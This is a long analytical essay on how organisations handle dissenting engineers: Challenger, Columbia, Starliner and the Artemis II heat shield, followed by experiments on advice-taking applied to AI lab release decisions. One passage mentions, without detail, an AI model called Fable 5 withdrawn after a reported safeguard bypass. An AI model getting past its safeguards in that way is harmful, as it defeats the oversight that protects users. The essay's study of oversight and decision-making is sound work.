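Thiokol's people asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, made their case again and gave up when they saw it was having no effect. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, Lund among them, then agreed to recommend a launch without asking the engineers to vote. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, refused to sign the recommendation, so a vice president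 in Utah signed and faxed it.

Mulloy and his superior at Marshall, Stanley Reinartz, did not mention the reversed advice to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, or to Jesse Moore, who had the final say. They were two levels below the top of the launch hierarchy and considered the matter settled at their own level. Moore approved the launch without knowing that the company that built the boosters had advised against it a few hours earlier.

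President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate the Challenger accident. In its June 1986 report, the Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position "to accommodate a major customer". It also thought it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

The argument at the teleconference had focused on flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both cool and warm weather. The commission added the undamaged flights, an analysis nobody had presented that night, and found damaged rings on all four launches with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Boisjoly was right about the cold, but a sceptical manager could find fault with the way he and his colleagues had argued it.

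NASA grounded the shuttles until September 1988 while engineers redesigned the joint. McDonald led that work at Thiokol.

### Normalization of deviance and structural secrecy

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the familiar account that managers overruled engineers to keep to a schedule. She had expected to find misconduct of roughly that kind, but changed her mind after years of studying documents and interviews.

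Her main alternative is what she called the normalization of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to accept a known fault as normal because earlier cases ended without disaster. The designers of the joint had expected no damage to the rings. When damage appeared, engineers calculated how much of a ring could burn away before it stopped sealing, and found that the damage so far was well below that limit. After the shuttle flew and returned safely, they compared the next damage with the amount they had already accepted, rather than with the original design. When gas later got past the first ring, they could cite the second as a backup.

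Vaughan's other term, structural secrecy, describes how an organisation's structure keeps people from knowing things even when nobody is hiding them. Specialists understand their own part and little else. Each level of management gets a shorter summary than the level below it, and safety reviewers rely on the people they review for information. Moore didn't know about the teleconference, which is an example of structural secrecy if Mulloy and Reinartz honestly thought they had nothing to report.

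The engineers did not oppose launches in the years before January 1986, as they should have if managers had simply been overruling them. Thiokol's own engineers did the calculations that made ring damage acceptable, and the company recommended flying every time, including after Boisjoly's letter. This strongly supports Vaughan's account. It also helps explain why the engineers' case sounded so weak on 27 January, when they asked for a limit that contradicted four years of their own advice.

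But her theory explains the half-hour in Utah much less well. By then the managers knew that the engineers in the room opposed launching, and four managers decided the question in a vote that excluded them. Boisjoly told the commission that the meeting had reversed the usual burden of proof, so that the engineers had to show beyond doubt that a launch was unsafe. A manager can do this without lying or breaking a written rule, and that night it amounted to overruling the engineers.

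### Columbia, 2003

Seventeen years later, NASA lost Columbia and its crew of seven. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a piece of insulating foam came off the shuttle's fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the front edge of the left wing. Columbia spent 16 days in orbit with the damage. When it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot air got in through the breach the foam had made and melted the wing's aluminium structure from inside.

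Engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of where the foam hit. NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to estimate the damage. Its members wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, and the board later counted three separate requests for images.

None of the three requests for pictures succeeded. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team, sent his to a manager in the engineering directorate, outside the chain of command for the mission. Another manager, Wayne Hale, had meanwhile begun asking the Defense Department for help informally. When Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, heard of this, she asked colleagues who had a formal requirement for pictures. She found nobody, but no one had asked Rocha's team. NASA withdrew its request to the Defense Department. Rocha drafted an email that called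 the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it.

Without pictures, the team relied on Crater, a formula for predicting damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Engineers had calibrated it with debris hundreds of times smaller than this piece. Crater predicted deep damage, but the team discounted the result because the formula usually overestimated damage. On 24 January the team briefed a manager, Don McCormack, and described large uncertainties. McCormack then told Ham's group within a few minutes that the analysis showed no threat to the safety of the flight. The board printed a critique of one of the team's slides, written by Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data. The slide had a reassuring heading, and the warning that this piece of foam was far outside the test data came at the very bottom.

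Foam had come off the tank on more than 80% of flights with usable pictures, and NASA had come to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had struck a booster, and managers let the next shuttle fly before anyone had found the cause. Ham also believed that the crew could do little about serious damage, so she saw little reason to look for it. That belief may have been wrong, because NASA engineers later worked out for the board that Atlantis might have reached the crew in time if managers had learned of the damage early in the flight. In July 2003, investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel, and it made a hole about 40 centimetres across.

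Structural secrecy fits this case better than it fits Challenger. Ham stopped the request for images, but she didn't know that the engineers assigned to the problem wanted them. She had heard a rumour that someone wanted images, but not who. She could have found out with one phone call, so the fact that nobody told her only partly excuses her.

The board adopted Vaughan's ideas, and one chapter of its report compares the two accidents under the heading of normalization of deviance. Vaughan worked with the board's staff and helped write that chapter, so it isn't independent support for her theory. The theory also has a problem with hindsight. Shuttles flew with many known faults, most of which never hurt anybody, and investigators who start from a wreck will find a history of accepting the fault that caused it. A fairer test would include flights that NASA's engineers argued over but that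 ended safely, such as Starliner and Artemis II.

### The technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned against blaming an accident only on the last step in a long process. It wanted to take some decisions away from people who were also responsible for cost and schedule. It proposed an independent engineering authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and would have to approve any exception to them. The authority would get its funding from headquarters rather than from the shuttle programme.

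Within a few years NASA had settled on the system it still uses, in which "technical authorities" in engineering, safety and health sit outside a project's own management. A project's chief engineer, for instance, works with the project manager every day but reports to the engineering department of a NASA centre and, above that, to the agency's chief engineer. The manager needs the technical authority's agreement to set aside a technical requirement or accept a serious safety risk. If they disagree, each can take the matter up their own chain of command, as far as the NASA administrator.

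In 1986, such a post would have given someone like McDonald a place to take his objections. Its holder can stop a manager from proceeding alone, but the administrator can still decide to fly. The holder also still needs the programme or its contractor to run the tests and share the results.

### Starliner, 2024

Boeing's Starliner is a capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. After the shuttle retired, NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX so that it would not depend on a single vehicle. SpaceX first carried astronauts in 2020. Starliner launched with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on 5 June 2024, for a test flight planned to last eight to 14 days.

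Engineers knew before Starliner's crewed flight that its thrusters might overheat. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), tests before the first uncrewed flight in 2019 had indicated that the thrusters would get hotter than they were qualified for, and thrusters then failed on that flight and on another in 2022. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heating problem. This resembles the process Vaughan described, because each time the capsule came back and engineers fixed the immediate fault or recorded an unexplained anomaly.

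Five of Starliner's thrusters failed as it approached the station, and for a time it couldn't move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of them and docked. NASA then spent eleven weeks deciding whether Wilmore and Williams should come home in the same capsule.

An independent team later interviewed 66 people about those weeks, and NASA released the team's 311-page report in February 2026. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, quotes at length from its account of the argument. Leaders of NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which managed the contract, and of Boeing's team kept signalling that they accepted the risk and were ready to undock. The technical authorities, the station programme and the flight controllers' directorate felt that these leaders undervalued or ignored their input. One interviewee recalled people saying, "Why bother? He's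 driving in one direction and that's what he wants."

Some interviewees thought that NASA's engineers had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Boisjoly had described the same reversal 38 years before. According to The Space Review, the main meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them for fear of missing the one that decided the crew's return. Other interviewees described yelling, and Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* reports that some described people berating safety engineers on muted microphones.

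Yet the cautious side won on 24 August, when NASA's leaders decided to bring Starliner back empty and leave the astronauts on the station until a SpaceX capsule could fetch them. The engineers still couldn't predict how much use the thrusters would withstand. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) reported that officials called the decision unanimous, and that Steve Stich, who managed the Commercial Crew Program, denied that there had been yelling and screaming in the meetings. Officials also said nobody had formally dissented because there had been no decision to dissent from. In 2024, then, they publicly described a tense but orderly discussion, but the investigators' interviews contradict that account.

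The technical authorities probably influenced this decision. Programme leaders had been ready to undock, and the investigators found that it took "governance intervention" to get more analysis before the final choice. But NASA also had a safe alternative, because SpaceX could bring the crew home. Thruster tests on the ground were also going badly, and they might have changed the leaders' minds without pressure from the technical authorities.

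Starliner landed in New Mexico on 7 September with nobody on board. One thruster on the crew capsule failed on the way down. Officials said at the time that a backup had prevented any loss of performance, and *Whither Starliner?* concluded that a crew would have returned safely. The later investigators agreed that the backup worked, but pointed out that a crew would have died if the backup had failed too. Those who had wanted to fly Wilmore and Williams home on Starliner could still say that the landing proved them right.

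NASA had the technical authority system throughout Starliner's development, but the thruster problem still got through to a crewed flight. Part of the reason is that NASA had bought the flights as a service and left much of the engineering to Boeing. As SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said this had left the agency without the knowledge it needed to certify the capsule confidently. An engineer with the authority to refuse a risk may still not know enough about a contractor's thruster to recognise it.

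The technical authorities also could do little about the programme's motives. In a statement reprinted in NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026), Isaacman said the aim of having two crew providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions. The schedule added to the pressure. In the five years before the flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date, so engineers who asked for more time were often asking for a delay.

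NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that reports to the agency and to Congress, faulted NASA for a simpler mistake, never declaring a mishap while Starliner was at the station. According to Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, a prompt declaration would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide about the crew's return. NASA finally classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, in February 2026. The cost alone was about 100 times the $2 million threshold for that category.

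When Isaacman presented the investigators' report, he went further than they had and blamed leaders "right up to the administrator of NASA", who in 2024 was Bill Nelson. He had his own reasons to blame them, as Nelson's successor and someone who had flown twice with SpaceX. But the investigators finished their work in November 2025, before he took office, so their findings don't depend on him.

By June 2026 NASA had new leaders in the programme and had rewritten the rules on who does what during a mission, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026). The next flight will carry only cargo and could be as late as mid-2027. The advisory panel evidently didn't consider the wider problem solved, because NASA's summary of the panel's 2025 report includes technical authority in a short list of the agency's biggest challenges.

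### Artemis II, 2026

In the Starliner case, NASA engineers argued with the agency's managers. In the dispute over Artemis II, the best-known critics were former NASA employees, and its current engineers mostly defended the decision to fly.

Artemis II was the first flight with astronauts in Orion, NASA's capsule for journeys to the Moon. Orion's heat shield is made of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away as the capsule re-enters the atmosphere. The Apollo capsules held Avcoat in a honeycomb that was slow to manufacture, and in 2015 NASA decided to switch to large blocks. Camarda (2026) writes in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that engineers at the Johnson Space Center filed a formal dissent against the switch and that the programme's leaders dismissed it. He also found a picture from a 2019 laboratory test that showed cracking, deep in a report that NASA had mostly withheld from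 the public.

The blocks first flew on Artemis I, an uncrewed test in 2022, and came back with pieces missing in more than 100 places. NASA's inspector general warned in a May 2024 report that a repeat could lead to the loss of the capsule or its crew, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA’s Orion Capsule Heat Shield Wore Away in More Than 100 Places*. Engineers were then considering whether to change the shield or the path of re-entry, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024).

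NASA's engineers eventually agreed on a cause. The heat shield's Avcoat let too little gas through, so gas that formed inside the hot material built up pressure and broke pieces off. Artemis I had dipped into the atmosphere, risen and come down again, which gave the pressure time to build. The shield for Artemis II was even less permeable, but NASA had installed it before Artemis I flew and couldn't easily remove it. In December 2024, NASA announced that the crew would fly with that shield on a modified path, to spend less time in the temperature range that caused the damage.

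Charles Camarda said that flying a crew was crazy. He had worked for NASA for 45 years as a heat-shield researcher and astronaut, and flew on the first shuttle mission after the Columbia disaster. Dan Rasky, who had spent more than 30 years at NASA working on heat-protection materials, also opposed flying a crew. Camarda writes that he offered in June 2023 to assemble a team of outside experts, and that NASA stopped him.

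### The January meeting

Isaacman, who had become administrator three weeks earlier, called a meeting at headquarters on 8 January 2026. Camarda attended, as did the engineers who had studied the shield, members of an independent review team and two journalists. Isaacman told a television station that he had wanted to hear dissenting opinions and that the meeting had reaffirmed his confidence. But Camarda writes that Isaacman opened by saying the decision was final, and that neither he nor NASA's Engineering and Safety Center could present their findings.

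Paul Hill, a former shuttle flight director who chaired the review team, gave a third version. He told Stahl that the critics had lacked much of the information. *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* (Stahl, 2026) also reports that two concerned former astronauts afterwards "appeared to accept the decision". Camarda's statement shows that he did not accept it, although a reader of Stahl's article alone would think that the dispute ended in January.

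The other former astronaut, Danny Olivas, did change his mind. He had served on the review team and still had serious doubts about a crewed flight when he arrived at the meeting. Wattles reports in *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home* that he was persuaded by the Crack Indication Tool, a computer program NASA's engineers had for estimating when Avcoat would begin to crack. Its predictions matched laboratory tests, and it could reproduce the conditions that had led to cracking on Artemis I.

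Camarda objected mainly that the tool predicts where a crack starts, while the danger comes from how it grows. The engineers had calibrated it on flat samples four to six inches wide, but the real shield is curved and 16.5 feet across. He compared the tool with Crater and with the O-ring model Thiokol had used before Challenger, because people had relied on both beyond the conditions of their tests. Olivas conceded that the tool could not predict crack growth, but he thought it good enough for the narrower question of whether the new path would keep the crew safe.

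Mission managers approved the launch unanimously. That is weak evidence that nobody objected, because NASA's leaders had also called the Starliner decision unanimous, even though people had spent the summer yelling about it. Artemis II launched on 1 April and splashed down off California nine days later with its four astronauts unharmed. In October, NASA reported that a detailed inspection of the heat shield had found nine places where charred material had come off, compared with 103 on Artemis I. Engineers estimated that cracking and loss had fallen overall by a factor of ten.

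Normalization of deviance doesn't fit NASA's handling of the Artemis II heat shield well after 2022. NASA delayed the mission twice, partly to collect more data, and changed both the re-entry path and the design of later shields. Olivas supported the flight but called the shield "a deviant heat shield", and people who have come to see a fault as normal don't usually describe it that way. The theory fits the earlier years better, if Camarda is right about the cracking in 2019. Secrecy also kept the Artemis II data from outside critics, while managers had access to it. At the time of Challenger and Columbia, by contrast, senior managers didn't know what their engineers knew.

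### Telling a correct dissenter from a mistaken one

Isaacman listened to two former astronauts with doctorates. One left the January meeting satisfied, and the other left more alarmed than before. He could not tell from their credentials or their confidence which of them to believe. The polish of an argument isn't a reliable sign that it is right either. Boisjoly was right even though his charts were incomplete, and Camarda's long, detailed statement contains at least one prediction that failed.

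It helps to judge each of a dissenter's claims separately. Camarda was right that the tool couldn't predict the growth of cracks, and the other side agreed. He also claimed that changing the path would do little to prevent material from breaking off, because between 40 and 45 per cent of the medium and large pieces lost on Artemis I had come off during the first period of heating, before the capsule rose again. If the new path had left those losses unchanged, and the small pieces had behaved in the same way, Artemis II should have had around 40 damaged spots, but it had nine. NASA inspected its own work and was still studying samples of the shield in October, but the gap is too large to be explained by differences in counting.

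The safe return itself is much weaker evidence about who was right. To use invented numbers, suppose that before the launch Isaacman had thought the chance of losing the crew was equally likely to be one in 20, as the critics believed, or one in 200, as NASA believed. A safe return was 95 per cent likely if the critics were right and 99.5 per cent likely if NASA was. After the crew returned safely, Isaacman should have lowered the probability that the critics were right from 50 per cent to about 49.

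A run of successes can mislead for the same reason. The shuttle lost two crews in 135 flights, or one in 67.5, although NASA had once estimated the risk at one in 100,000. NASA had completed 24 flights without losing a crew before the Challenger accident, and with a risk of one in 67.5, the chance of such a run is about 70 per cent.

Camarda expected Artemis II to come home safely but, according to Wattles, feared that a good landing would convince NASA's leaders that they had decided well. Olivas agreed, saying that we sometimes get lucky and then "convince ourselves we're better than we really are". The inspection is better evidence than the landing because it showed how the shield behaved, and NASA's engineers had said beforehand what they expected to see. Leaders who want to learn from a dispute can ask both sides for such predictions before a flight.

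Two sceptics came to accept NASA's plan, which is also some evidence in its favour. Olivas began with doubts and spent a long time with the data, and Hill had expected to reject the plan. But Camarda alleges that the head of the review team insisted on a report without dissenting opinions, and he describes a member who at first refused to fly on such a mission but changed position after hearing mostly one side. If that is accurate, the team's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. NASA could easily have strengthened that evidence by giving Camarda the documents earlier and half an hour to speak. Hill's point that critics lacked information is fair, but NASA had kept nearly all of the review team's report from the public and allowed Camarda one day with the technical papers.

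A leader can sometimes make a good decision without knowing which side is right. Photographing Columbia's wing would have taken only some effort and perhaps caused NASA some embarrassment, so NASA should have granted Rocha's request even if he was probably mistaken. Bringing Starliner home empty was expensive, but it protected the crew whichever side was right about the thrusters. But for Artemis II, replacing the heat shield or flying without a crew would have meant a long delay, and NASA pointed out that a new manufacturing process would bring new uncertainties. Isaacman had to judge the engineering, or at least which engineers to trust, and the inspection suggests that he trusted the right ones about the flight path. Later Orion capsules will carry more permeable shields, so NASA is unlikely to fly this design again and learn how much of the result was luck.

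## How much weight decision-makers give to expert advice: the experiments

Isaacman had to decide how far to trust people who knew more about heat shields than he did. A leader in that position can ignore an expert's view, accept it or move partway towards it. Psychologists have measured how far people move, mostly with students answering questions with known answers. Economists have also run a few experiments with mayors and other officials, whose choices are closer to those of a minister or a lab head.

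### The weight of advice

In the standard experiment, a participant (the "judge") writes down a numerical estimate, sees an adviser's estimate of the same thing and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it completely. Judges occasionally overshoot the advice or move away from it, but *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites an estimate that this happens in perhaps fewer than 5 per cent of cases.

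Suppose a lab's chief executive puts the risk that a new model will cause serious harm at 2 per cent, and an expert puts it at 20 per cent. If the executive gives the advice a weight of 0.3, the estimate rises by 0.3 × 18 = 5.4 points to 7.4 per cent, nearly four times the original figure. But if the executive would delay the release only for a risk above 10 per cent, the advice doesn't change the decision. Changing it would take a weight of more than about 0.44.

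The measure suits dates and prices better than small probabilities. Some people think about risk in multiples, so they see 20 per cent as ten times 2 per cent. On that scale, an executive who moves three tenths of the way from 2 to 20 per cent reaches only 4 per cent. So we can't directly convert a weight measured with one kind of question into how much somebody's view of a rare disaster would change.

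A judge who is as accurate as the adviser should give the advice a weight of about 0.5, because averaging two independent estimates cancels part of the error in each. More generally, if neither person tends to estimate too high or too low, the best weight is the judge's error variance (the average squared error) divided by the sum of both variances. A judge whose typical error is twice the adviser's should use a weight of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. With that weight, the executive in the example would move to 16.4 per cent.

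### Holding on to the first estimate

People usually discount advice in favour of their own opinion. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured how much weight people gave advice in three studies, and in a fourth asked what they would pay for it. Participants could tell good advice from poor, but they discounted both. They also formed a view of an adviser quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

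*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), a follow-up, examines this discounting in detail. Thirty Israeli students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw another student's guess for each and could revise their own, with a small bonus for accuracy. The average weight they gave to the other student's guess was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5. The weight varied a good deal between answers. It was about 0.3 or less in 58 per cent of them and about 0.7 or more in 22 per cent.

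The advice still cut the students' average error from 56 years to 45. Yaniv calculated that adding 0.17 to every weight, which would have raised the average to the best value, would have cut the remaining error by only 3 to 6 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance. Most of the possible improvement came from hearing a second opinion at all. This result depends on the adviser being another student, because someone who gives a real expert a weight of 0.27 loses much more accuracy.

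Yaniv thinks people discount advice because they know their own reasons but can't see the adviser's. If he's right, experts who explain their reasoning should have more influence than the advisers in these experiments, who gave only numbers. He argues that vanity isn't the main cause, because students who knew less gave advice more weight (0.33) than students who knew more (0.20), which suggests they were somewhat aware of their own ignorance.

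In a second study, with 48 students, Yaniv varied how far the advice was from the student's first guess. Students with above-average knowledge gave nearby advice a weight of 0.33 and distant advice a weight of 0.17. The weight did not decline with distance among the less knowledgeable half. In a third study, with 76 students and artificially constructed advice, it declined in both halves, so the difference between the halves is less certain than the general effect. An expert whose estimate is furthest from the leader's may therefore get the least weight, even though that expert would have the most to add if correct.

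*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), the best summary of this research, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, participants gave advice a weight of 0.39. The average was 0.32 when the experimenters' description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. Some studies that found low weights seem to have gone unpublished, and correcting for this would lower the 0.48 figure to about 0.41.

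People therefore give more weight to advice from someone they believe is an expert, though probably not enough. A weight of 0.48 would be nearly right for an adviser who knows as much as they do, but it is too low for one who knows much more. After Bailey and colleagues controlled for other factors, only the description of the adviser clearly affected the overall weight participants gave to advice. They could not establish a separate effect for the accuracy of the advice, but they could code accuracy for only about a third of the results.

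### Power and confidence

Unlike students, leaders have power. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) tested whether power affects how much weight people give to advice. In one experiment, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. Some then wrote about a time they had power over others, some about a time they lacked it, and a control group about recent meals. They all saw an adviser's estimates, which were correct to the nearest dollar, and could change their own. Those who had written about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had written about lacking it and 0.26 for the control group.

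A similar experiment with 126 students, who estimated university tuition fees, gave weights of 0.19 and 0.25. In both experiments, people who had recalled having power were more confident in their first answers, though those answers were no more accurate. See and colleagues concluded that power reduces advice taking by raising confidence. In the second experiment, the powerful group's final estimates were also about $1,270 further from the true fees, but this difference could fairly easily have arisen by chance.

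Remembering power for a few minutes is very different from running a company, so See and colleagues also surveyed 208 people about to start business school, most of whom still had jobs, and asked their co-workers how open each was to advice. People who reported more power at work tended to be rated less open, but the link was weak and was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for gender, time spent working together and how good a leader the co-workers thought the person was. The co-workers also tended to rate people who took advice as better leaders. Since confidence helps people become leaders, some leaders may have discounted advice before they had any power.

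Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, went further and reported that powerful people discount experts as heavily as novices. They used much the same writing exercise. In their second experiment, 132 students estimated the money in jars of coins, and some learned that their adviser had practised the task with feedback. Students who had recalled lacking power gave advice an average weight of 0.63 and gave more weight to practised advisers. Students who had recalled having power averaged 0.14 and did not distinguish between practised advisers and others. In the third experiment, with 199 students, the powerful group completely ignored an adviser from the top 5 per cent of performers in 56 per cent of their judgements, compared with 7 per cent for the powerless group.

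Tost and colleagues suggested that an expert's advice makes powerful people feel competitive. Their fourth experiment supported this, because powerful participants gave more weight to experts' advice than to novices' when they had been encouraged to feel cooperative. If that holds for executives, an expert might be more persuasive by presenting a warning as help with the leader's project than by asserting superior knowledge.

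There are good reasons to treat these results with caution, however. In the second experiment, power changed the weight of advice by 0.49, more than five times the difference that See and colleagues found with a similar exercise and task. Harvard also revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after concluding that she had committed research misconduct in four papers, not including this one. She denies the misconduct. The claim that powerful people can't tell experts from novices therefore needs confirmation from researchers with no connection to the original experiments. There is stronger evidence for the smaller effect, that power makes people somewhat less open to advice.

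### Unequal partners

In the experiments described so far, the judge made the final decision and saw the adviser's opinion only as a number on a screen. In a meeting, people with different levels of skill decide together, and experts also have to choose how hard to argue for their own view.

In *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (2015), Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues tested 98 men from Denmark, Iran and China, working in pairs. In each of 256 rounds, each man watched two brief displays, then said which one had contained a faint target and how confident he was. When the two disagreed, one of them, chosen at random, decided for the pair. A good decider would consider how confident each man was and how often each was right.

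The men gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight, however much their skill differed. According to Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), the better partner was right in about 70 per cent of disagreements, but when the final decision was his, he gave way more than 40 per cent of the time. The worse partner gave way only about half the time when he decided. The bias remained when the researchers showed both men their scores, when they paid for correct joint decisions and when they secretly made the task harder for the weaker partner.

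Someone who is right in 70 per cent of disagreements, and has no other information, should never give way. If he gives way at random in 40 per cent of them, his final answer will be right only 54 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). Giving way helps only if he can tell, perhaps from the other man's confidence, when he is likely to be wrong. Medical Xpress is therefore not quite right to report that the better partner should have given way 30 per cent of the time, to match his error rate.

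Unlike the students who discounted advice, the better partners in this study trusted the other person too much. One of the researchers, Bahador Bahrami, suggested that people may share a decision to avoid sole blame for it, or may not want to exclude a partner. Either motive could affect people at work too. An engineer who knows more than anyone else in the room may soften a correct warning out of politeness, and a manager may then discount the softened version. But the study included only men, and nobody's career depended on the result, so it is hard to say how strong the effect would be among colleagues.

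### Facts that only one person knows

A group can also fail because nobody mentions a vital fact. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", in which members can identify the best option only by combining what each of them knows. In the original experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. When every student had all the facts, 83 per cent of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the facts so that no student alone could see who was best, only 18 per cent did, although the groups had the same information between them.

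Part of the reason is that a fact known to more members has more chances to be mentioned. If each of four members has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know will come up 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one knows. Most members also arrive preferring the wrong option, because the facts they share favour it, and a single new fact seldom changes their minds.

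This finding has held up well. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of more than 3,000 groups. Groups that had to pool their knowledge were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which every member had all the information. Experiments by Stasser and colleagues found that groups brought out more of the unshared facts when everyone knew beforehand who was the expert on each topic.

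The students in these groups had no reason to hide anything and no boss in the room, yet they overlooked what one of them knew. This makes the failure to pass on Rocha's request during the Columbia flight less surprising. People in a company can tell from a specialist's job title what that specialist is likely to know. But an AI lab's agents and systems change quickly, and colleagues may not know which engineer has seen a particular fault.

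### Mayors, city departments and development officials

Field experiments with governments test the influence of research findings more often than that of a single expert's opinion. Their great advantage is a control group, which lets researchers estimate what officials would have done without the information.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that together covered 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors and other local officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they heard them. They valued studies with large samples more than studies with small ones. In the second, the researchers told a randomly chosen set of mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This raised the probability that a municipality sent such letters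 by ten percentage points.

The information therefore influenced about one in ten of the municipalities that received it. The result also shows that decision-makers can often fail to act on evidence they believe, even when the policy, like these letters, is cheap, brings in money and gives hardly anyone a reason to oppose it.

In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) studied a later stage, when decision-makers already have the evidence. They followed 30 US cities that had run 73 randomised trials of small changes to their letters and other messages to residents, with help from a specialist team. The cities had asked the questions and produced the evidence themselves, so distrust of outsiders was hardly an obstacle. Yet they later used the tested version in only 27 per cent of cases.

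Whether the cities kept a change depended most on whether the trial had altered a message they already sent. The strength of the evidence did little to predict which changes they kept. Cities kept 67 per cent of the changes to existing messages, but only 12 per cent of the changes that involved a new message. A city sends its annual tax letter every year anyway, so the improved wording stays in use. A new letter needs someone to remember it, a budget and perhaps a new approval. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to this inertia, although the cities did not choose at random which trials would use existing messages.

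In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) asked people who work on development policy to predict a programme's effect, then showed them results and asked again. Many took part at workshops run by international development banks. Participants changed their predictions more when the results were better than they had expected than when they were worse. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were, so an uncertain estimate could change their predictions almost as much as a more certain one.

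The US government forced Fable 5 off the market after a single reported bypass, although officials' optimism might suggest that they would underreact to warnings from AI experts. Neglect of uncertainty fits that decision better. The response may also depend on whose programme the bad news concerns. Development officials want their own programmes to work, while an administration may be quite ready to believe the worst about a company it dislikes.

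### Rare and disputed decisions with high stakes

None of these experiments involved a decision like stopping a training run, so the average weights of 0.3 or 0.4 are the results least likely to carry over to one. Participants usually saw one number from a stranger and could not ask for reasons, consult anyone else or order another test. An executive can do all of these things and has much more to lose than a small bonus. Those stakes might make the executive listen more carefully, or hold more firmly to a plan that has already cost billions.

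Giving advice little weight isn't always a mistake outside the laboratory, either. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that people bring to experiments a caution that serves them well elsewhere, where trusting the wrong person can do them serious harm. Advisers on AI often have something to gain. A lab that tells officials its model is safe wants to sell it, and a rival that says the opposite may have its own motives. The formula for the best weight assumes that advisers' errors are independent and unbiased, which leaders can't take for granted when their advisers work for the same company or have read the same papers.

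The research is even less useful for understanding disputes between experts. Fewer than 6 per cent of the studies that Bailey and colleagues pooled involved advice from several people. A leader who hears estimates of 20 per cent from one specialist and 0.1 per cent from another has to judge which to believe, and a single weight of advice can't describe that choice. The researchers also knew the right answer in most of the experiments, but nobody knows it for the long-run risks of AI, so it may never become clear whether a leader gave an expert too much weight or too little.

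The importance of an adviser's perceived quality probably does carry over to decisions about AGI. If people judge advice by the description of the adviser even when the experimenter knows the true answer, they are unlikely to do better when nobody can check. Titles, fame and a confident manner will then probably count for more in arguments about AGI than in arguments about thrusters, which engineers can test.

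The uneven way advisers gain and lose reputations is likely to hurt people who warn of rare disasters. A serious risk can go many flights without causing an accident, as happened with the space shuttle before Challenger. An engineer who correctly warns of the risk before each of those flights has no accident to point to, and a manager who judges advisers by outcomes will stop listening.

The hidden-profile finding, that groups often fail to discuss information only one member has, may be the most useful experimental result for a frontier lab, because the failure doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to experts. A company can counter it by naming a person responsible for spotting each kind of fault and asking each of them directly before a release. This takes little effort and works whether or not the leader is good at weighing what they report.

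The ten-point effect in Brazil probably overstates the influence of advice that would take a lab months to follow or set a government against a large industry. The inertia in American cities is more likely to apply to labs and ministries, since they also rely on routines. If so, a researcher who wants a new safety test should try to add it to a review already done before every release. If the researcher recommends a separate process, everyone in the meeting may agree to it without there being anyone to carry it out.

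## Scientists without authority and the atomic bomb, 1944 to 1954

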